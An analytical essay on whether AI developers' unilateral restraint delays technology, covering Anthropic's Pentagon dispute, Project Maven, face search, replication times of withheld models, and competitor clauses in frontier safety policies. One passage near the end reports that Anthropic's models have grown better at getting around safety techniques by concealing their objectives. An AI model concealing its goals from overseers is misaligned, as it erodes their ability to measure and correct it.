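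The legal dispute continues. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the measures against Anthropic as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The Pentagon could still choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for saying no (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). Anthropic had challenged a second designation, made under a different law, in the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on September 25 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

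Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would let the government punish any company that fell out of favor (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

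### Google and Project Maven

Google had already refused to continue working on Maven, the program from which Palantir had to remove Claude. In September 2017, Google signed a contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage with AI. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest and around 12 resigned, according to Android Authority's *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash* (2018). On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

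Google gave up more than one contract, because the deal was part of Greene's effort to sell cloud services to the government, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). But Google did not rule out other military AI contracts, The Intercept (2018) reported. Shortly before the contract ended, Kent Walker, a senior executive, repeated the promise not to renew it but seemed to hedge on whether Google would cut all ties with Maven, according to The Intercept (2019).

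Observers at the time did not expect the decision to slow the military down. Trajectory Magazine's *Google to Separate from Project Maven* noted that Microsoft and Amazon had competed for Maven contracts and had met less resistance from their employees. Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019) reported that the military technology company Anduril had a Maven contract by March 2019, the month Google's ended. According to Data Center Dynamics, Microsoft began related work in 2019 for about $30 million, and Amazon in 2020 for about $20 million. The Next Web (2019) reported that Palantir was also working on Maven by December 2019.

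It is unclear whether any one of these companies took Google's place. In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson questioned the claim that Palantir and Anduril had "taken over" from Google, because public records do not show what Amazon and Microsoft did next. Maven involved several suppliers, and some of the later contracts might have existed even if Google had stayed. The work of another contractor, Rebellion Defense, was reportedly a failure, while the Pentagon later certified Palantir as the only company whose system met its requirements.

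Google probably caused little delay by leaving, because it kept working for nine months after announcing its decision. Amodei likewise promised a smooth transition to another provider. An orderly exit avoids putting soldiers at risk, but it makes a refusal less likely to prevent the work.

Google itself later returned to military work. Poulson reported that it won a small contract to sell AI for processing aerial imagery to the Pentagon and the Army National Guard. In February 2025, Google removed a pledge not to develop AI for weapons from its AI principles. In April 2026, news emerged that it had agreed to let the military use its models on classified systems for "any lawful purpose". Google accepted these terms, which Anthropic refused, within eight years of leaving a drone project. Employees protested again, but this time Google told them that it "proudly" works with the military, according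 to Fortune (2026).

### Face search and Clearview AI

Engineers at Google and Facebook built tools that, by their account, could identify any face. The New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill found that the companies did not release them. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff in 2021 that the ability to identify someone at a dinner party was "hugely controversial" and that the company needed to debate it with the public, according to a summary of Hill's reporting by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Hornyak, who reviewed Hill's book *Your Face Belongs to Us*, wrote that the companies had decided the technology was too dangerous to make widely available. Bosworth's remark suggests that they also worried about the public's reaction, as Google did with its chatbot.

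Other developers were less cautious. Fortune (2016) described a Russian app that could identify a stranger on a bus from a photograph. Men were using it to track women, and the police had begun to embrace it. In January 2020, Hill revealed that Clearview AI had built a similar service for American police. More than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it, by the company's count. Its database held over three billion images that Clearview said it had taken from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and millions of other websites, according to a passage from Hill's article quoted in the online discussion *Sure, that might lead to a dystopian future or something, but* (2020).

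Facebook and Google had withheld their own face search tools while running websites from which Clearview could collect photographs for a rival one. Their restraint also meant that Clearview did not have to compete with them. A start-up would have struggled to sell face search to the police against two of the world's largest technology companies, which already had enormous collections of photographs. No public account shows that Clearview's founders entered the business because the larger companies had stayed out, but they probably benefited from the lack of competition.

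Clearview has since expanded and now advertises a database of more than 40 billion images, according to Reason's *Is Facial Recognition a Useful Public Safety Tool or Something Sinister?*. Legal action has restricted it more than its competitors' example did. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit with the American Civil Liberties Union by agreeing not to sell most private companies in the United States access to its database. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million.

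Google and Facebook worried most that anyone would be able to identify anyone. That has only partly happened, because ordinary people cannot search Clearview's database, but other tools have brought it closer. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) carried a report on one tool that takes a photo of a face and finds other pictures of the same person online, including some the person did not know existed.

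### How the three refusals compare

| | How soon a substitute came | Whether it was as good | What happened to the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | OpenAI signed within hours; full replacement took about seven months | The Pentagon says users prefer it, but there is no independent comparison | Classified work moved to rivals; OpenAI's contract kept some limits |
| Google and Project Maven | Other companies were at work by the time Google left | Mixed: one contractor reportedly failed and another became the sole certified supplier of a later system | Moved to other companies |
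| Google, Facebook and face search | A Russian app existed by 2016; American police were using Clearview by early 2020 | Good enough for hundreds of police agencies | Delayed, then established in police work; less common among the public |

How quickly a substitute appeared depended largely on whether a customer was waiting. The Pentagon had money, a deadline and several willing suppliers. Nobody had ordered a face search engine from Google or Facebook, so no substitute appeared until a company was willing to break what Hill described as a taboo. Once one company did, Google's and Facebook's restraint no longer kept the technology from the police, much as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

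OpenAI signed its deal quickly, which fits the prediction that a competitor soon takes a refused contract, but the work itself took longer to move because Palantir and others had to rebuild software around different models. A company that withdraws after its product has become part of a customer's systems therefore causes more delay than one that never bids, and gives the customer more reason to retaliate.

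The race models leave out retaliation. In them, a company that holds back loses only what its rivals can take, whereas the Pentagon also tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers. By early May, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, and Fortune noted that Google could cite the legal and business risks of refusing. Some of these companies may have wanted the business, while others may have feared being treated like Anthropic.

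## How long withheld models took to replicate

Google and Facebook kept their face search tools private, but police got the technology once Clearview AI built its own. The time others need to match a withheld model varies widely. A team at Brown University published a copy of GPT-2 after six months, while OpenAI released a near match for Claude Mythos Preview after about two weeks. Studies that compare many models give a better idea of what is typical.

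### GPT-3 and its replicas

OpenAI followed GPT-2 with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. The company described it in a paper in May 2020 and soon let customers use it through an API, but never published the weights.

In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, finished in December 2022, Ben Cottier traced how models similar to GPT-3 spread. He studied nine models, including GPT-3. Seven were "GPT-3-like", meaning that they had a similar design and purpose, took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, and were about as capable as GPT-3 or better. The other two were clearly weaker, but he found them interesting for other reasons.

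Cottier counted a model as a replication only if a different group trained it from scratch with the same design and it scored within 2% of the original on the same tests. Meta's OPT-175B barely qualified, with scores about 2% lower on average across 14 tests. He acknowledged that the threshold was somewhat arbitrary. If he had set it at 1%, he would have found no replication of GPT-3.

How long GPT-3 remained out of reach depends on who was trying to get an equal:

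- DeepMind finished training a better model called Gopher in December 2020, after 7 months. It did not publish the results for another year.
- Researchers could apply to download OPT-175B from May 2022, after 23 months.
- The general public waited longer. In mid-November 2022 Cottier was still 90% confident that nobody had published a freely downloadable model that was clearly better than GPT-3. Meta's LLaMA, which outperformed GPT-3 on most tests, leaked online in March 2023, after 33 months.

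The main obstacle to replication was computing power, followed by expertise. Cottier estimated that OpenAI used $49 million worth of computing to develop GPT-3, including trial runs (90% confidence interval: $15 million to $130 million). Meta needed only about $6 million worth for OPT-175B, partly because it had newer chips that could be up to six times as efficient. It could also use software and research that others had published in the meantime. Still, $6 million was over a hundred times the cost of the Brown team's final training run.

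EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3. It got free computing from the cloud company CoreWeave, but its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, had only 20 billion parameters and fell well short of GPT-3. Cottier estimated that the training settings OpenAI published saved anyone copying GPT-3 about 8% of the computing cost. He guessed that access to OpenAI's training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months and Meta about two weeks. If he is right, withholding the code slowed a volunteer group more than a large company, though neither effect was large compared with a delay of nearly two years.

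Much of this rests on Cottier's judgment. He spent roughly 500 hours on the project and consulted about 30 experts, but many of his estimates span a factor of ten, and all his cases are language models from a period of about two years.

### What rivals learned from the announcement

DeepMind and Google already had the money, engineers and computing power to build a model like GPT-3. According to Cottier, they had not realized how useful such a model would be or how predictably models would improve as they got larger. OpenAI's paper showed them both, although OpenAI withheld the model itself.

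In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier estimated that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both companies' work by six months (90% confidence interval: 1 to 18 months). He could not tell whether they learned most from inside information, the paper or the excitement that followed it. Irving, who worked at DeepMind at the time, told him that colleagues had already begun building larger models but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

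OpenAI had tried to limit this effect by writing the paper to avoid hype and by delaying publication for what Cottier estimated was about four months. A senior OpenAI employee recalled that the wait was nerve-racking because it would have been "really costly" if someone else had published first. No one did, but Cottier thought that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would probably have made the same discovery in about six months and might have made it in as little as one, so a rival could have published during the delay.

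A developer that announces a model and then withholds it has already helped its strongest rivals. The time from announcement to replication does not measure this help, because the announcement itself may have sped up the replication.

### The reaction against closed models

Cottier described EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience as part of a "reactive" push for openness, because they published models partly in response to companies that would not. Meta complained in its paper on OPT-175B that restricted access had made it harder to study the bias and toxicity of large models. BigScience, an international research collaboration, wanted academics and small companies to have their own models. It trained its model, BLOOM, on a French public supercomputer with €3 million in support from French research agencies.

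Withholding GPT-3 gave other groups a reason to copy it, as withholding GPT-2 had given the Brown team a reason to copy that model. These groups took little from OpenAI, since they gave their models away and Google and DeepMind had already built better ones. Researchers who wanted to examine such a model gained the most.

Cottier expected this pattern to continue for at least five years, and four years later it has. He gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers would publish less than before. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it didn't disclose the model's size or training method. Google has kept the weights of its Gemini models private, which Cottier thought more likely than not, but it releases the weights of a smaller family called Gemma.

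He also gave a 70% chance that at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models and deliberately publish its own. That has happened so far, but mostly not through Meta, the company he suggested. Meta offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only through an API, according to Epoch AI data. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu now publish such models instead.

His least accurate forecast was that the leaders would stay more than two years ahead of other developers. They may still be that far ahead of universities and volunteers, but several well-funded start-ups are now only months behind.

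### The image generators of 2022

Image generators spread much faster than GPT-3. In April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which turns written descriptions into pictures. It let a small group try the model while others joined a waiting list. Google described two generators of its own, Imagen and Parti, but released neither, citing the risk of misuse and offensive material in the training data.

| 2022 | Event |
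|---|---|
| April 6 | OpenAI announces DALL-E 2 with limited access |
| May 23 | Google describes Imagen without releasing it |
| June 22 | Google describes Parti without releasing it |
| July 20 | OpenAI starts inviting a million people from its waiting list |
| August 22 | Stability AI and its partners publish the weights of Stable Diffusion |
| September 28 | OpenAI removes the waiting list for DALL-E 2 |

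Stable Diffusion came out 138 days after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 and 91 days after Google described Imagen. It was not a copy of either, and it was weaker at following complicated descriptions. But it was free, it ran on a good home computer, and anyone could alter it.

The four and a half months between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion understate how long replication took, because Stability AI built on work that others had already published. Researchers in Munich had published the underlying design in December 2021. The training images came from a nonprofit called LAION, whose volunteers had collected links to billions of captioned pictures because companies kept their own collections private. OpenAI had published CLIP, the component that Stable Diffusion used to interpret text. Cottier uses the term "diffusion cascade" for this process, in which developers gradually publish the parts that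 others need to rebuild a closed model. With those parts available, the final training run cost only about $600,000, according to Stability AI's chief executive.

There was certainly unmet demand for image generators. In June, while most people were still waiting for DALL-E 2, a much cruder imitation called DALL-E mini became an online craze. But it is less clear that withholding DALL-E 2 created the demand. Much of it came from the publicity around the model, and a full release would have produced more. Some people also wanted a model they could run for free and modify, which OpenAI's service would not have given them even without a waiting list. Enthusiasts kept building on Stable Diffusion after DALL-E 2 opened to everyone, which suggests this group was large.

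Withholding DALL-E 2 did not cause Stable Diffusion's release, but it probably helped Stability AI by giving the model a bigger audience. Stable Diffusion would have seemed less remarkable if everyone had already been using DALL-E 2. Stability AI raised $101 million that October. Midjourney, another start-up, had opened its image generator to the public in July and gained users in the same period.

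OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 37 days after Stable Diffusion came out. On September 19, it had begun letting users upload and edit pictures of real faces, which it had previously prohibited. OpenAI attributed both changes to better safeguards. Competition may have hurried the company, but it had begun admitting people in large numbers a month before Stable Diffusion appeared, so it would probably have opened the service fairly soon anyway.

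Google withheld Imagen for longer, but its research helped others in the meantime. In August, its researchers published DreamBooth, a method for training Imagen to generate images of a particular person or object from a few photographs. Within weeks, outsiders had adapted the method to Stable Diffusion.

### How far open-weight models lag today

Recent studies measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Customers can pay to use most of these closed models, so the studies show how long withholding weights keeps a capability from becoming freely downloadable. They are less informative about models that nobody outside the developer can use.

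Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index that combines many tests. For each open model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights came out. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By December 3, no better open model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind at its release.

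Open models' lag behind closed ones drops when a strong open model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Measuring the lag only on those release days makes open models look closer than they usually are. Epoch AI instead averaged it over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. The average was four months when an open model counted as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better, and six months when the open model needed the higher estimated score.

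The choice of tests affects the measured lag even more. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) compares results on 17 tests, measuring the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. The lag was four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private tests. Developers of open models may be training on the public questions or very similar tasks. However, people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies for open models, and faulty hosting can lower the models' scores and exaggerate the lag.

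The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking and uses 70 short tasks and a few longer simulated attacks.

| Measurement | When in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January–May | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
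| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | Spring | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | Spring | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | About 8 months |
| AI Security Institute, hacking | July | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | November–December | 2 months at release, 3 months by December 3 |

Estimates of the lag can differ by several months even for a single model. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while the AI Security Institute found it comparable on short hacking tasks to a model released five months earlier. On a long simulated attack, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier that had not been among the best at hacking.

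It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. In hacking, it had narrowed from the six to ten months that the institute measured for most of 2025. But Epoch AI found that the lag on its general index rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

All these lags are much shorter than the 23 months it took to match GPT-3, even though the best models have become far more expensive to train. This is probably because several companies can now raise enough money to train such models and choose to publish their weights. In 2020, the companies that could afford to replicate GPT-3 mostly kept their models private, and the groups that wanted to publish had to find someone to pay for the computing.

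### How much time withholding buys

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and another company will publish an equally good open-weight model in July. Withholding the first model until April delays public access to that level of capability by three months. Withholding it for a full year delays access by at most six months, because people can download the other model from July. If a rival starts selling an equally good closed model in March, ordinary customers wait only two months, although the rival's safeguards may still prevent some misuse until July.

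This assumes that the open model's developer makes progress independently. But the developer may also train its model on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation and requires access to the closed model. If the open model depended entirely on distillation, releasing the closed model in April instead of January would also delay the open model by three months, from July to October. Withholding would then gain more time than the simple calculation implies.

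Some indirect evidence suggests that distillation matters. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that it was far behind on hacking and suggested distillation as a possible reason. This would make sense if the closed models refused hacking questions, since a competitor cannot train on answers it never gets.

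On current figures, a developer that keeps an advanced model's weights private can expect an open-weight model with similar test scores in roughly four to eight months. Mythos Preview fits this range. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in the Anthropic post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived about five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. A delay of a few months can still be useful if people have something specific to do in that time, such as repairing software, but it is of little use against dangers that would take years to address.

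Two models with similar scores can differ in usefulness. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind on Raschka's index in January 2025, around the time when *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claimed that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That is surely an exaggeration, but companies with many business customers learn from problems that tests leave out. The same article said the newer GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic so much money, so the practical gap may have narrowed since.

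Hardware adds another delay for some users. The largest open models need expensive servers, but Epoch AI has found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year of their release. Someone with only a home computer may have to wait several months longer than a company or a government.

The figures also leave out gaps that nobody has closed yet. As of December 3, 2026, no open model had reached the level of Claude Fable 5.2, so its lag was still unknown. If progress in open models stalled, the recorded lags would still look short for some time.

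Cottier knew of only two explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3, and one of them failed. If nobody tries to copy a withheld model, it has no replication time to record. Known replication times therefore come disproportionately from famous models that others badly wanted, and a less famous model might stay unavailable for much longer.

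## How safety policies came to depend on what competitors do

If rivals can match a withheld model within a few months, a company that promises to wait until its safeguards are ready may give up a lot to delay the technology only briefly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each allowed for this by making some precautions in their written safety policies depend on what competitors do. Although each company writes its own policy and can change it, the policies are useful evidence of what the companies believe about acting alone, because critics can compare successive versions.

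### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risk, in September 2023. It was the first company to publish such a policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organization.

The RSP consisted of if-then rules. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summed up the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If its safeguards fell short, Anthropic would have to stop, even if its competitors did not.

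Anthropic loosened some of the details long before it gave up this promise. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would lead to more testing rather than automatically to stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic justified these changes by citing what it had learned about testing and threats, and did not mention rivals.

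Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. It lists the precautions Anthropic plans to follow whatever others do and a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference between the two lists is roughly what Anthropic thinks safety requires but will not promise to do alone. It is largest for the most dangerous capabilities. If a model could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that the industry go further and make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights.

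Anthropic still held to some limits after weakening its written promise. Two days after version 3.0 came out, Amodei refused the Pentagon's contract terms, although a competitor was likely to accept them.

### The argument against pausing alone

In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which no one can get a good result without the others' cooperation. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

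1. The overall risk of catastrophe depends on several AI developers.
2. Society should care about this overall risk, not about the safety of one company's models.
3. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace.
4. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
5. A pause by one careful developer could therefore make the world less safe, so it should not promise to pause regardless of what others do.

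Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision more bluntly to TIME. He said that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, but they don't show that pausing alone is harmful. Suppose three developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is about 14%, and it falls to just under 10% if one stops. The pause would increase the overall risk only if it raised each remaining developer's risk above about 7.4%.

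The argument therefore depends on the third and fourth premises, that rivals might become more reckless during a pause or might miss out on research that would have made their models safer. The 2013 race model supports the third premise only under some conditions. In its two-team example, a more careful leader raised the risk of disaster when the teams were moderately hostile but lowered it when they were as hostile as possible.

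The fourth premise is much stronger for a long pause than for a short one. A developer that delays a training run can still study the models it has, and Anthropic kept using Mythos Preview while restricting everyone else's access. But if a developer stopped for years, the models most worth studying would belong to other companies, and many of its researchers might leave to work on them.

Anthropic wrote that the situation in which a company makes things worse by pausing alone "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It kept that sentence in July, after it had restricted Mythos Preview for nine weeks. The new policy is therefore evidence of what Anthropic expects its rivals to do, not of what they have done. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic continued its own.

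Competition was only one reason for the rewrite. In a post about version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertain results made a weak case for action, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

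Some safeguards may also be impossible for any single company. The research organization RAND defined a security level, SL5, that would stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, and judged it "currently not possible". If Anthropic had required SL5 for its most advanced models, the old promise could have stopped its work for years even without competitors. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

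By contrast, Anthropic reported that it had implemented ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. It gave up the promise because of safeguards it expected to need later, not because the existing ones had put it at a serious disadvantage.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (2026), contains three safety commitments that depend on what rival developers do. This version took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the latest when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2.

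| Scenario | What Anthropic needs to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or will have one imminently, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a similar argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
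| General upleveling | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. It does so if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and to keep accelerating.

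On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended share filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It may therefore be close to meeting the capability condition in the first scenario. But it would also need clear evidence that OpenAI, Google and all other developers were well behind. The leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another.

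The second scenario is also hard to meet, because one careless or secretive competitor would rule it out. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors and an independent 80% chance of finding strong evidence about each, it would have strong evidence about all four only 41% of the time.

Anthropic is thus most likely to have at least one close rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown, which fits neither of these situations. Appendix A does not require any delay in that case, although race models predict the most danger there. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgment.

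Anthropic can still choose to pause development. Some readers were unsure about this in February, so in version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic made clear that it could do so whenever it thought this appropriate. The current version adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. The delay to pretraining that Anthropic announced in November 2026 seems to have been a voluntary pause of this kind, since Amodei did not present it as required by Appendix A. The clarification does not oblige Anthropic to pause, so outsiders cannot use it to hold the company to anything.

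### When a lead shrinks during a delay

In the first scenario, Anthropic promises to delay only while it has a significant lead, and delaying uses up that lead. Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model at the start of January and has clear evidence that its nearest competitor will need until July. Anthropic needs five months of work before it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. The policy does not define a significant lead, so suppose Anthropic sets the threshold at two months.

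If the competitor keeps to its plans, Anthropic's lead shrinks by a month every month. At the start of May it is down to two months, and Anthropic's duty to delay ends with one month of safety work still to do. If the competitor speeds up and the lead shrinks by one and a half months every month, the duty ends after about 11 weeks, when Anthropic is about halfway through the work.

What Anthropic must do next depends on the competitor's safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that the competitor can contain its own risks, and no one else is close, the second scenario applies and Anthropic must match those safeguards before it goes ahead. If the competitor is careless or keeps its safeguards secret, Anthropic has no further duty to wait. It could release its model in May with the work unfinished, although it might choose to wait anyway.

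In this example, the policy guarantees that Anthropic will finish safety work that takes up to four months, but not work that takes longer. It also limits what a rival can gain at Anthropic's expense, because Anthropic never has to wait so long that it falls behind. This is close to Scott Alexander's hope that careful companies would build up a lead and use it for safety work, though how much they can do depends on the size of the lead.

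Under the rule, Anthropic must delay for as long as it believes it is well ahead. A rival that benefits from the delay therefore has a reason to hide how quickly it is catching up, since disclosing its progress may end the delay sooner.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its *Preparedness Framework* when it revised the policy in April 2025. The clause applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of capability, under several conditions:

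- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place by default but can loosen them if a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it is well ahead or its rivals are careful. This difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. OpenAI then has to keep its safeguards because it cannot confirm that a rival has been careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay, since it cannot show that it has a clear lead or that all its rivals are careful.

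As written, OpenAI's clause is the stricter of the two. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met, and "more protective" could mean only slightly more. If the most careless developer rated 3 out of 10 for safety, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 4 and still satisfy that condition. The condition about overall risk is the main protection against such a drop, but applying it requires a difficult judgment about what would have happened otherwise.

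In August 2026, OpenAI followed the framework and paused some work on Astra, even though Anthropic was a strong competitor at the time.

The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* presented some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. Google warned that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others did the same. Unlike OpenAI, Google did not specify how badly a rival would have to behave before it relaxed its own precautions, or how far it could relax them.

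Making a precaution depend on what competitors do makes more sense for some precautions than for others. If several companies have equally dangerous models, one company's excellent protection against theft does little good, since thieves can steal another company's model. But monitoring a company's own AI agents for sabotage is useful even if no other company does it.

### What Anthropic tells investors

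Companies can be sued for misleading investors, so a prospectus like the one Anthropic filed in October 2026 is in some respects more reliable than a blog post. The risk of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to list every conceivable problem, so a warning does not mean the company considers the problem likely.

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. The company also warned that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Its 2023 policy would have required a pause in that situation, but investors now have to consider that Anthropic might not pause.

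The prospectus also gives reason to think that safety work may take longer in the future. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If it does, Anthropic would find it harder to make the strong argument that Appendix A calls for, and would need a larger lead to finish the work in time.

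Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down alone. He noted that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. But a month later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed the start of a training run. The prospectus was therefore a poor guide to whether the company would make a short delay, though it may be a better guide to whether it would make a long one.

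A long delay would be expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $895.4 billion. That equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Some of Anthropic's agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, as Mills reported, so the company could not cut its costs much by training less. Rapid growth would make the commitments easier to meet, but that growth depends on keeping up with competitors.

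Ordinary shareholders would have trouble forcing Anthropic to abandon a delay. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of shareholders' general voting power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses the directors who hold most of the board's seats. Pressure to resume training would more likely come from Anthropic's computing bills or from employees who own shares than from a shareholder vote.

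### Broken promises and permission to lower standards

Some critics regard version 3.0 as a broken promise. The blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that the pause was the only commitment in the 2023 policy that really bound the company, and that it disappeared once keeping it might have hurt the business. This overstates the change, because Anthropic still promises to delay in two of the three scenarios. But those are the scenarios in which delay would hurt it least, because it is either well ahead or faces rivals that are taking similar care over safety.

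*responsible scaling policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, defended the change. It pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A footnote in the October 2024 version did allow Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another company passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections.

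Careful readers therefore had some warning, but the author conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". People who joined or supported the company because of that impression have a reasonable complaint, even if the footnote was there all along.

GovAI's analysts thought it was better, on balance, for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. This is persuasive if Anthropic would have broken its promise. If there was a fair chance that Anthropic would have kept the promise, dropping it removed some restraint, because even an uncertain promise makes it more embarrassing to continue.

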